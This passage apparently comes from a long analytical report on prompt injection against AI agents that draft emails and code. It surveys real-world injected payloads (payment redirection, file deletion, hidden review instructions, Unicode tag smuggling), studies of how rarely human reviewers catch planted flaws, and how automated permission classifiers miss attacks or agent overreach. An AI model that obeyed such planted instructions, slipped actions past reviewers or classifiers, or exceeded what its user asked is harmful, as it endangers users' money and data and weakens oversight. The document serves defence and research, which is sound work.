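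An instruction steered the model as it wrote a draft, and a person committed that draft during real work. The rejections were a real loss, but they were the organisers' penalty for a broken promise, not the kind of harm an attacker does.

The figures don't show how often reviewers caught the phrases, because nobody knows how many used a model and deleted them. In the organisers' experiments, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so some model-written reviews never contained the phrases. Reviewers who broke a promise to write the review themselves are probably also less careful than most. The phrases were harmless, so a reviewer who noticed one had little reason to remove it.

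Some authors have tried the same trick for their own benefit. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists eighteen manuscripts with hidden requests for a favourable review. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, now treats such instructions as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). If a person submitted a model's review that hidden instructions had slanted, and a weak paper was accepted in place of a better one as a result, the case would pass all four tests. That may well have happened, but there is no known public record of it.

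### Injected instructions on the open web

Two measurements from April 2026 show how often people attempt prompt injection. Google searched for common injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. Its Gemini model then judged the purpose of each passage, and people checked the results.

Most matches from the phrase search alone were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Some security researchers even address AI agents directly. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, opened a report on real-world injections it had seen with a notice telling agents not to follow the examples.

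Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several sites had commands to delete the user's files, but these mostly looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so we can't tell whether the increase was dozens of pages or thousands.

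Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security firm Forcepoint, describes ten examples from live websites. One gives complete steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another directs donations to a payment link. Others are hard to take seriously, such as a request for a poem about corn and an instruction to repeat the word "cows" throughout a summary. A request for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so that page may be a puzzle.

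Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but doesn't identify an agent that carried one out. He also takes similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling, though site owners copying a joke from each other would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

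Both companies counted instructions on web pages, but an instruction does no harm until an agent follows it. They also searched only the web, while Ruth's agent mostly reads email. The phishing emails that Mascellino reported in October show that attackers have started using email too, but not how often they succeed. The web attacks have also continued. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

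Businesses also plant instructions. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts seeking data from the user's computer, as a measure against abuse, and said in December that it would stop. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a bundle called Haiou that removes restrictions from OpenAI's coding agent Codex and changes the agent's standing instructions so that it advertises another company's service. If the user sent a client a document containing such an advertisement, the case would nearly pass all four tests.

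### Why the record may overstate the danger

Five of the seven earlier cases in the table are demonstrations, and PromptArmor made three of them. Security firms sell protection against these attacks, so a successful demonstration is good publicity, and a failed one probably stays unpublished. A few researchers can also produce many reports quickly. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a report a day on flaws in different AI tools, according to Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that successfully attacked AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

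Incident databases sometimes record a demonstration as harm. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to summarise and classify news reports. Its entry *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants* labels Pillar Security's demonstration an "AI Incident" whose harm is "direct and realized", although it names no victim. Another entry, *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), reports that nearly a million users were exposed and that "safeguards" prevented the damage, although AWS said a syntax error prevented it.

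By 17 November, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 cyberattacks in which the attacker used AI. An attack can qualify even if the attacker only asked a chatbot to write malware and didn't steer anyone's agent.

Demonstrations are still useful evidence that an attack can work in a real product. They may also have reduced the number of attacks on record, because vendors often patch the flaws that researchers report.

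Google explains the small number of real attacks by saying that attackers weigh effort against reward. Prompt injection used to be difficult, and agents often failed to carry out the malicious action. An attacker could instead just email a false invoice to the accounts department. Google expects prompt injection to become more attractive to attackers as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

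### Why the record may miss attacks

A successful attack through a draft would leave few traces. When Ruth sends the reply with the price in its link, the firm's log shows that Ruth emailed a supplier, and nothing is missing from her mailbox. If the firm later gets a worse deal, it has no reason to suspect that email. The firm will discover a false account number when the real supplier asks for its money. But unless the firm has kept a record of what the agent read, investigators may well treat the loss as ordinary invoice fraud.

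Even a victim who works out what happened may prefer not to publish it. The expected number of disclosed cases is therefore

disclosed cases = successful attacks × P(victim notices) × P(someone traces the harm to the draft, given that the victim notices) × P(victim publishes, given that someone traces it)

If each of these probabilities were one in ten, a thousand successful attacks would produce one disclosed case on average, with more than a one in three chance of producing none. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones.

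The ICML reviews show that finding hidden payloads depends heavily on knowing what to look for. The organisers found 795 of these reviews because they had planted the phrases themselves and could search for each pair. An attacker who planted something in people's drafts could search for it just as easily, but would have no reason to publish the result.

However, the record would also be empty if nobody had carried out such an attack, so an empty record isn't evidence that hidden attacks exist. Undetected attacks are also more plausible when the losses are small. Investigators uncovered the Bybit theft because $1.5 billion was missing, and researchers could find postmark-mcp and GlassWorm because the malicious code was public. If approved drafts had repeatedly cost companies millions, at least one investigation would probably have become public by now. A leaked price or customer list is much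 easier to miss, and we can learn very little from the public record about how often such leaks happen.

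## How often reviewers catch planted flaws

Researchers can't tell from the public record how often people approve a steered draft, but they can measure it in experiments by planting a flaw and counting the reviewers who stop it. The catch rate of a reviewer or tool is the share of planted flaws or attacks it stops. Published catch rates for people range from 3% to more than 80%, and much of the difference seems to come from what the reviewers expected to find.

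### Code review with and without a security instruction

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code that registered new users for a web service. The researchers had planted two flaws. If a database request failed, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

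Of the 33 reviewers who got no special instructions, one (3%) found the logged password and seven (21%) found the use of MD5. The other 117 were told that the researchers were interested in security issues. About 46% of this group found the logged password, and about 62% found MD5. Some also had a checklist of either 22 questions based on a popular security guide or seven questions chosen to fit this code. Neither checklist made a significant difference, although both had questions that pointed to the planted flaws. A few reviewers said they had ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

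Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds. The share who found MD5 tripled, which is still a large gain from a short instruction. Reviewers without it mostly said they had been looking at other things, such as code structure, or didn't know enough about security. One assumed that somebody else would do a separate security assessment.

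A team can easily give its reviewers the same instruction, but each person in the experiment did only one review, so we don't know whether it would still work on a reviewer's hundredth review. The volunteers may also have been keener than most reviewers, since only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it.

Reviewers also catch some kinds of flaw more often than others. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people code for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the code had a textbook flaw that let a user's text run as a database command, and 52 (65%) found it. For the other 66, the code accepted negative numbers that a user could exploit, and only 14 (21%) noticed. Both flaws came from a failure to check what the user had typed.

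The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the database flaw, and seven more found the problem with negative numbers. The remaining 60 never found the flaw in their code. An attacker who can choose which flaw to plant would presumably avoid well-known ones.

### An agent's code that passes its checks

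The people in these experiments reviewed code that appeared to come from another developer. Review matters even more when an agent writes the code. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them work with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first request, even when they had just discussed the relevant risks in the interview. They left security until they reviewed the code.

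Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people review a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. In two of them, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, such as a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

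Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 65 cases they did more than run the compulsory checks, so laziness alone doesn't explain the misses. But many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases a participant's test or question exposed the defect, but in five of those the participant didn't recognise it. The fix rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

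The participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at four or five out of five. The time they took was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their programs had failed. Participants then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. One said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions. A firm could try planting harmless flaws in its own drafts and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed.

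The effect may not last long, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. This is weak evidence, because the group with the trouble-free task had only six people, but most reviewers of real drafts go through far more than one trouble-free draft between attacks.

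### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The largest experiment tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code, which asked their permission before running commands. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

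Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue is the likely reason, although the testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

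Hidden payloads should get past reviewers at least as often as these commands did. The screen showed the whole command, so a tester who read and understood it had enough information to refuse it. A reviewer can't see a blind-copy recipient that the preview leaves out or a web address written in invisible characters.

However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Ruth, who has to answer for an email sent in her name, may well read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most permission prompts with the classifier.

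Some evidence comes from real work, where people do have something to lose. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because the people who chose the classifier may have been doing different work, but it suggests that real stakes don't make people reliable reviewers.

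Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and suggests that many click without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate can't show it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. Many of these rejections are probably about the approach rather than safety, but they show that people do read and refuse some of what an agent presents. A plan is usually easier to understand than a command, and it concerns something the user cares about. A short email is probably more like a plan in both ways, so 13.6% may underestimate how often reviewers catch obvious problems in an email's text.

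### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many harmless ones. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have told the US government's standards agency that approval fatigue is a core weakness of human approval, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. In its comparison, a program that asks a person about hundreds of actions is more likely to ask about the dangerous one than a program that asks about five, but the person may be approving everything by the time it comes up. It is therefore best to ask about only some actions. Microsoft has similarly argued that agents should refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to a person.

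People also deal with too many prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information, such as when it named a script without showing what the script would do.

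Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unwanted actions. When a model handled the routine actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones, participants blocked slightly fewer, 53.9%.

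A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For each category, they chose to allow such actions, forbid them or have the agent ask. This group saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but they and their rules together blocked only 97 of 245 unwanted actions (39.6%). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions the agent asked about. Perhaps they felt their rules had already dealt with the worst actions.

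Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so these results don't contradict the drop after 50 prompts in Anthropic's study. They also don't measure how often people catch attacks, because the agent described each action plainly, no outsider was steering it, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. For example, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

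The rates may also be higher than in Anthropic's study because unwanted actions were more common. They made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's study and half in the test by Hossain and colleagues, where people also did better than Anthropic's testers. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. A person who has already seen several bad requests has good reason to expect another, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect.

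### Letters, emails and medical notes

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied office tasks as well as programming. Their 303 participants worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, for instance by hiding instructions in a CV or an email. Each person did three of nine tasks and could then report anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had noticed anything, and 2.7% correctly described the attack.

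The task closest to approving a draft was writing a cover letter, where injected instructions made the agent produce a poor one. Only 6.3% of people with the general disclaimer noticed anything. In the email task the rate was 9.3%, but this is weak evidence about a commit gate because participants had no draft to inspect. The agent sent a reply containing private information and then deleted it.

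An alert interrupted other participants when the agent produced something suspicious. The share who noticed a problem rose to 40% for cover letters but only to 15% for email. Li and colleagues think the difference depends on how easily people can check the warning, since a bad letter is much easier to recognise than a false email. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing a warning, because they took it as a sign that the system was protecting them. Software would have to detect a possible attack before it could show such an alert, and it could then also hold the draft back.

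People with technical expertise did worse than others, at 6.8% against 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox", but the gap is small. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%. Those defects were in the code itself, where programming skill helps. It helps less when the code or text looks fine and the attack is in the material the agent read.

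Doctors checking AI-written medical notes have done much better. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a draft recorded a splint and a dressing the patient had never received. Five of six physicians removed the false entry, and the one who left it was the least experienced. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often correct details such as names and doses. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

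These results show that people can review drafts well when they know the subject, have something independent to compare the draft with, and expect mistakes. When errors are as common as in the speech-recognition notes, a reviewer soon learns to look for them. But nobody had planted these errors to escape notice. *For the record* also notes that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to realise that something is missing. An attacker could exploit this by having the agent leave a warning out of a report.

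### What a catch rate does to the risk

A simple calculation shows how little a low catch rate helps. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 contains a payload, and that a reviewer stops 13.6% of the bad drafts and wrongly rejects 3% of the harmless ones. The share of bad drafts among those the reviewer approves is

P(bad | approved) = (0.001 × 0.864) / (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) ≈ 0.00089

or about one in 1,120. Without any review it would have been one in 1,000.

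If 100 of 100,000 drafts were bad, this reviewer would stop about 14 of them and reject about 3,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the rejections would be false alarms, so even a conscientious reviewer would get very little practice at recognising an attack.

The table gives the same calculation for other kinds of review. The figures are only illustrations, since they combine rates from different experiments, and the 3% for an instructed reviewer is an assumption.

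| Review | Catch rate | Harmless drafts rejected | Bad drafts among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1 in 1,000 |
| One reviewer | 13.6% | 3% | 1 in 1,120 |
| Two independent reviewers | 25% | 6% | 1 in 1,260 |
| One reviewer with a security instruction | 46% | 3% | 1 in 1,800 |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.4% | 1 in 9,050 |

If either of two reviewers can stop a draft, and they make their mistakes independently, their combined catch rate is

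1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 0.25

Reaching 90% would take 16 such reviewers. Real reviewers are also rarely independent. Colleagues tend to look for the same things and trust the same tests, and they often use the same display, as Bybit's three signers did. Each may take less care because someone else is checking. A firm would probably gain more by asking one reviewer to focus on security than by adding a second who looks for the same things.

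A low catch rate is more useful against an attacker who tries many times. If ten of a firm's drafts contain payloads and reviewers have a 13.6% chance of catching each one, they have about a 77% chance (1 − 0.864¹⁰) of catching at least one. On average, eight or nine of the ten would still go out. But the one they caught could lead the firm to the others if the reviewer reported it and didn't just press "reject". Many reviewers would probably take the payload for the agent's mistake, as with the deniable flaws in code.

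### Automated reviewers

The classifier that outperformed Anthropic's testers is part of Claude Code's auto mode, where it decides, instead of the user, whether an action may run. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast check looks at each risky action and lets most of them through. If it flags an action, the model reasons more carefully before deciding. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. The user takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

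The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. An agent under an attacker's control therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and instructions in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic's injection probes check the files and web pages separately.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

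Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with artificial cases, and used the results to improve it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Even a reviewer that catches 89% of attacks is weak against someone who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would get through would be 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%.

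Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from the firm Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence about automated review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated reviewer switched on. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

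*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, a separate agent that approves or refuses actions that would take the coding agent Codex outside its restricted environment. According to OpenAI, it approves about 99% of the actions it reviews, and sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

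The two companies' reviewers work from different information. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) notes that the Codex reviewer also reads shortened versions of what the agent's tools return, and can look things up. These abilities can help it work out where a value came from, but also expose it to text an attacker may have written. Claude Code's classifier avoids that exposure, but Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a value or made it up. A similar classifier for email couldn't tell that an account number came from an attacker's message.

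In the experiment with 1,053 testers, adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943, because the testers refused just six that the classifier had allowed. They caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall, which suggests that those commands were also harder for people. Most of the testers were evidently not reviewing carefully, however, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves and says the classifier does not replace careful human review.

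The classifier also doesn't check Claude Code's edits to files inside the user's project, because people can review those edits later. A planted flaw in a pull request would therefore usually reach the code reviewer unchecked. Teams can use an AI code reviewer, like those that Yang and colleagues tested on accidental flaws. However, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Agrees Too Much* that persuasive descriptions can sway automated code reviewers. Removing the description restored detection in all the affected cases.

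## Cleaning a draft before it is approved

Sanitization removes or disables dangerous elements of a draft by fixed rules, such as a ban on remote images. Reviewers get tired, but a program that deletes every invisible tag character works as well on the thousandth draft as on the first. Unlike a fixed rule, a classifier estimates whether something is an attack, and it is sometimes wrong. Microsoft prefers defences that guarantee a particular attack will fail, and uses classifiers to make other attacks harder.

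A fixed rule can miss a dangerous element that is spelled unusually. For example, a rule against a certain domain may fail if numeric codes replace some letters in the address, even though a browser would open the same site. The cleaner therefore first converts the draft to a canonical form, which is one standard representation for all inputs that mean the same thing. Unlike sanitization, which deliberately removes content, this conversion should preserve the draft's meaning.

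### The order of the steps

A full cleaning pipeline has eight steps, but few drafts need all of them. HTML is the code behind web pages and formatted email, and Markdown is a simpler notation that many AI models write in.

| Step | What the cleaner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decode | converts codes into the characters they stand for | `&#233;` becomes é |
| Normalize | picks one sequence of code points for each character | e followed by a separate accent becomes é |
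| Handle invisible characters | deletes or marks them | a tag inside "funding" disappears |
| Reduce formatting | keeps only HTML and Markdown elements on an approved list | white text on white becomes black |
| Handle remote content | drops it or fetches it through a proxy | a tracking pixel disappears |
| Expand links | displays each full address | "our terms" gains the address supplier.example/terms?ref=485 |
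| Replace formulas | keeps only their results | =B2*C2 becomes 1,200 |
| Reformat code | parses it and writes it out in a standard layout | an instruction far beyond the right edge of the screen moves to its own line |

Decoding comes first because the later steps can't recognise a character that is still encoded. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* gives the example of the letter a followed by an HTML code for an accent. Unicode's rules treat this text as already normalized because it contains only ASCII characters, but a browser displays an accented letter. A search for tag characters would miss any that are encoded the same way. But the cleaner should decode exactly as many times as the receiving program does, because one extra round could turn a harmless explanation of HTML into working HTML.

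For formatting, a list of approved elements is safer than a list of banned ones, because an attacker needs only one element that the ban missed. The cleaner parses the message and rebuilds it using only paragraphs, lists, bold type and links. Colours aren't on the list, so any white text in the draft comes out black and Ruth can read it.

The cleaner has to remove a remote image's address as well as the picture, since Checkmarx found an AI agent that requested an image without displaying it. A proxy still passes on any data in the address. A firm that wants its logo in every email can embed the picture in the message.

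The cleaner must expand links without opening them, because opening a link would send the data. If a link is shortened, the cleaner can only mark its destination as unknown. It must also remove network functions from formulas before calculating the other functions, or the calculation will send the request.

Leroy and Davis's tool for inserting direction marks in Hebrew and Arabic code also deletes stray ones, without changing the program's meaning. It reports an error if it can't make a line display correctly. A project can require every change to go through the tool. But the tool adds invisible characters, so any rule that deletes such characters has to run first.

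### What Unicode normalization changes

Unicode often has more than one way to store the same character. The letter é can be a single code point, U+00E9, or the letter e (U+0065) followed by a combining accent (U+0301). The two should look and behave the same, but a program that compares code points will treat them as different. Normalization Form C (NFC) splits characters into the parts listed in Unicode's tables, sorts any accents into a fixed order, and then rejoins the parts where the tables allow, so both versions of é become U+00E9.

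NFKC does the same, but its first stage also replaces characters that look different from others but mean roughly the same, such as the joined "fi" that some fonts use (U+FB01), the no-break space and superscript digits. It turns the joined "fi" into an f and an i, and the no-break space into an ordinary space.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) warns developers not to apply NFKC blindly. NFKC changes 2⁵ into 25, and it would change Ruth's order for 1¼ tonnes of steel to 11/4 tonnes. The Consortium recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, such as user names, especially where security matters. A cleaning program can therefore convert the email to NFC and apply NFKC only to a temporary copy used for comparing names.

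Neither normalization form removes tag characters, joiners or variation selectors. Apart from reordering accents, normalization changes only characters that have an entry in its tables, and tag characters have none because they aren't alternative ways of writing anything.

Normalization also leaves most look-alikes unchanged. Leroy and Davis call the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic letters that look like A "confusable but not equivalent" because they belong to different alphabets. Merging them would corrupt Russian and Greek text. NFKC does merge some look-alikes, such as the micro sign and the Greek letter mu.

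The word "normalize" can mislead developers. After the spam campaign that split words with tags, Microsoft advised them to "normalize before you match", and meant this to include stripping invisible characters. Calling only a standard NFC or NFKC function, however, leaves every tag in place. Leroy and Davis mention a related operation, NFKC_Casefold, that does remove invisible characters. It also converts capitals to lowercase, so it works for comparing names but not for preparing an email.

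### One word from beginning to end

Suppose a draft contains a word that looks like "fiancé" but is stored with a joined "fi", a Cyrillic а, an invisible tag after the n, and an HTML code for the accent.

| Part of the word | Stored | Decoded | After NFC | After NFKC | Tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joined fi | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+0066 U+0069 | U+0066 U+0069 |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 |
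| n | U+006E | U+006E | U+006E | U+006E | U+006E |
| invisible tag | U+E0020 | U+E0020 | U+E0020 | U+E0020 | none |
| c | U+0063 | U+0063 | U+0063 | U+0063 | U+0063 |
| é | U+0065 `&#x301;` | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+00E9 | U+00E9 |

The result still has a Cyrillic letter where the ordinary word has the Latin a, U+0061. A check for mixed alphabets would flag it, but the cleaner shouldn't replace the letter automatically, because the Cyrillic letter may be correct in another word.

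If the tag had been between the e and its accent, NFC could not have joined them, and the cleaner would have had to normalize again after deleting the tag.

Deleting invisible characters can create new ones. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that the programming language Java stores each tag character as two halves. If a complete tag sits between two loose halves, deleting it joins them into another tag. AWS's code therefore also deletes loose halves and repeats until the text stops changing.

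### What cleaning can damage

Persian needs the zero width non-joiner in some words, such as the one for "update". In Hindi and other Indian languages, joiners determine how a group of consonants appears. Many emojis also depend on joiners. A family emoji can consist of several people with invisible joiners between them, and without the joiners it appears as separate faces. If the cleaner deletes tag characters, the Welsh flag becomes a plain black flag.

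Deleting invisible characters can change a draft's meaning as well as its appearance. Unicode has three invisible characters that mark a passage of text and a note attached to it. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* warns that if a program deletes only these markers, the note runs into the main text, which can produce "an unreadable result or, even worse, an opposite meaning". The program should delete the note and its markers together, or keep both.

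Normalization can also change what code does. Leroy and Davis describe a program that counts printed lines with two counters. Both counters have the same French name, but one spells é as a single character and the other as an e with a separate accent. The program works while the language treats these as two names, but once the language treats them as one, it always reports a total of zero. Leroy and Davis also advise that programming languages never silently normalize the text inside strings, because the program may need that text unchanged.

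Other losses from cleaning are easier to foresee. A catalogue needs its pictures, and a budget won't update when a price changes if its formulas have all been replaced with numbers. Replacing every formula makes sense for a finished report, but in a working budget the cleaner should replace only the formulas that contact the internet.

Narrower rules avoid much of this damage. A cleaner can keep tags that spell one of the three flags, and keep joiners where they affect the letters around them. Leroy and Davis recommend a similar test for names in code. The test accepts the non-joiner in the Persian word but warns about one in the middle of the English word "Version", where the non-joiner has no effect.

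### Deleting, blocking or marking

Deleting a suspicious element lets work continue, but it destroys evidence. If the cleaner silently removes 200 tag characters from a reply, Ruth never learns that somebody has steered her agent. The same attacker may also have changed an account number in the next paragraph. A cleaner that deletes should at least keep the original and record what it removed.

Blocking holds back the whole draft until someone has investigated. It is the better choice for characters that almost never have a legitimate use, such as tag characters outside flag emojis. An early internet draft by the engineer Paul Hoffman, on preparing text for comparison, already had separate lists of characters to delete and characters to prohibit, with tags on the second list. AWS offers code that deletes tags and a filter setting that blocks text containing them. It recommends testing the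 filter on normal traffic first, because false alarms stop legitimate work.

Marking leaves the element in the draft but makes it visible, such as by showing a small box with the code point inside. This suits elements that are often legitimate, such as unusual links and formulas. But it leaves the decision to the reviewer, and many reviewers approve things they should have refused. Marking every joiner in a letter written in Persian would also make the letter unreadable. If a marked element stays in the draft, the recipient's assistant may still read it.

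### What the large products remove

Microsoft blocks Markdown images that could carry data out of Copilot, and certain untrusted links, according to its 2025 account of its defences. Its Microsoft 365 Copilot documentation refers more generally to removing "unnecessary data egress mechanisms" and doesn't list them. For attacks it can't adequately detect or block, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. Its example is "Draft with Copilot" in Outlook, where the user has to approve the text and send the email.

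Microsoft relaxed its removal of links because it was inconvenient. Copilot Chat no longer removes links that appear in an answer's sources. If it compares complete addresses, it should still remove a link to which an injected agent has added Ruth's price, because that exact address isn't in any source. But it would keep a link to a false login page if the link came from an attacker's email among the sources.

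Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists Markdown sanitization and the removal of suspicious URLs among five layers of defence in Gemini. Google says the sanitizer blocks all external images, so an attack like EchoLeak wouldn't work. For links, Gemini relies partly on Safe Browsing, Google's service for recognising dangerous sites, which may well miss a domain that an attacker has just registered.

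OpenAI deletes tag characters before its models read them, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, from 2025. At that time Claude, Gemini and Grok could still follow instructions written in tag characters, although Embrace The Red had reported the problem to all the major vendors, in most cases more than 16 months earlier. Sourcegraph fixed its coding agent, Amp, by cleaning the text itself. Such cleaning protects the agent's input. For output, ChatGPT has the check on exact web addresses described earlier.

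Anthropic's Excel add-in and GitHub's file pages only warn about risky content and don't remove it.

Many of these protections apply to what an assistant displays to its own user, but somebody else's program will display the draft. If Gemini doesn't show an image but leaves the image's address in the text, and the user pastes that text into an email, the recipient's program may load the image. The cleaner therefore has to change the stored draft.

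### When two programs read the same text differently

A cleaner can apply its rules correctly and still miss a payload if the receiving program parses the text differently. The EchoLeak attack used such a difference to get an image, written in a less common notation, past Copilot's filter.

It can be unclear where a web address in ordinary text ends, because each mail program applies its own rules for which characters belong to the link. A cleaner that stops one character too early checks a different address from the one the recipient opens. The Unicode Consortium's standard for detecting links, last revised in February 2026, should reduce such mismatches where developers adopt it.

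Leroy and Davis give the example of a code comment warning that the program must not stop yet, because it has to close a file first. An invisible character in the middle of the comment ends the line in Ada 2005 but not in the editor, so the second half of the warning runs as an instruction and stops the program. In a Python example, a function seems to return a vector, stored under an italic r, but returns a single number. Python applies NFKC normalization to names, so the italic r and the ordinary r are the same variable.

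The best remedy is for the cleaner to write a new message from the structure it has recognised, using only the most common notation, so that the next program is unlikely to read it differently. The cleaner should reject anything it can't parse. For code, it should use the same parser as the compiler.

### Harm in the meaning

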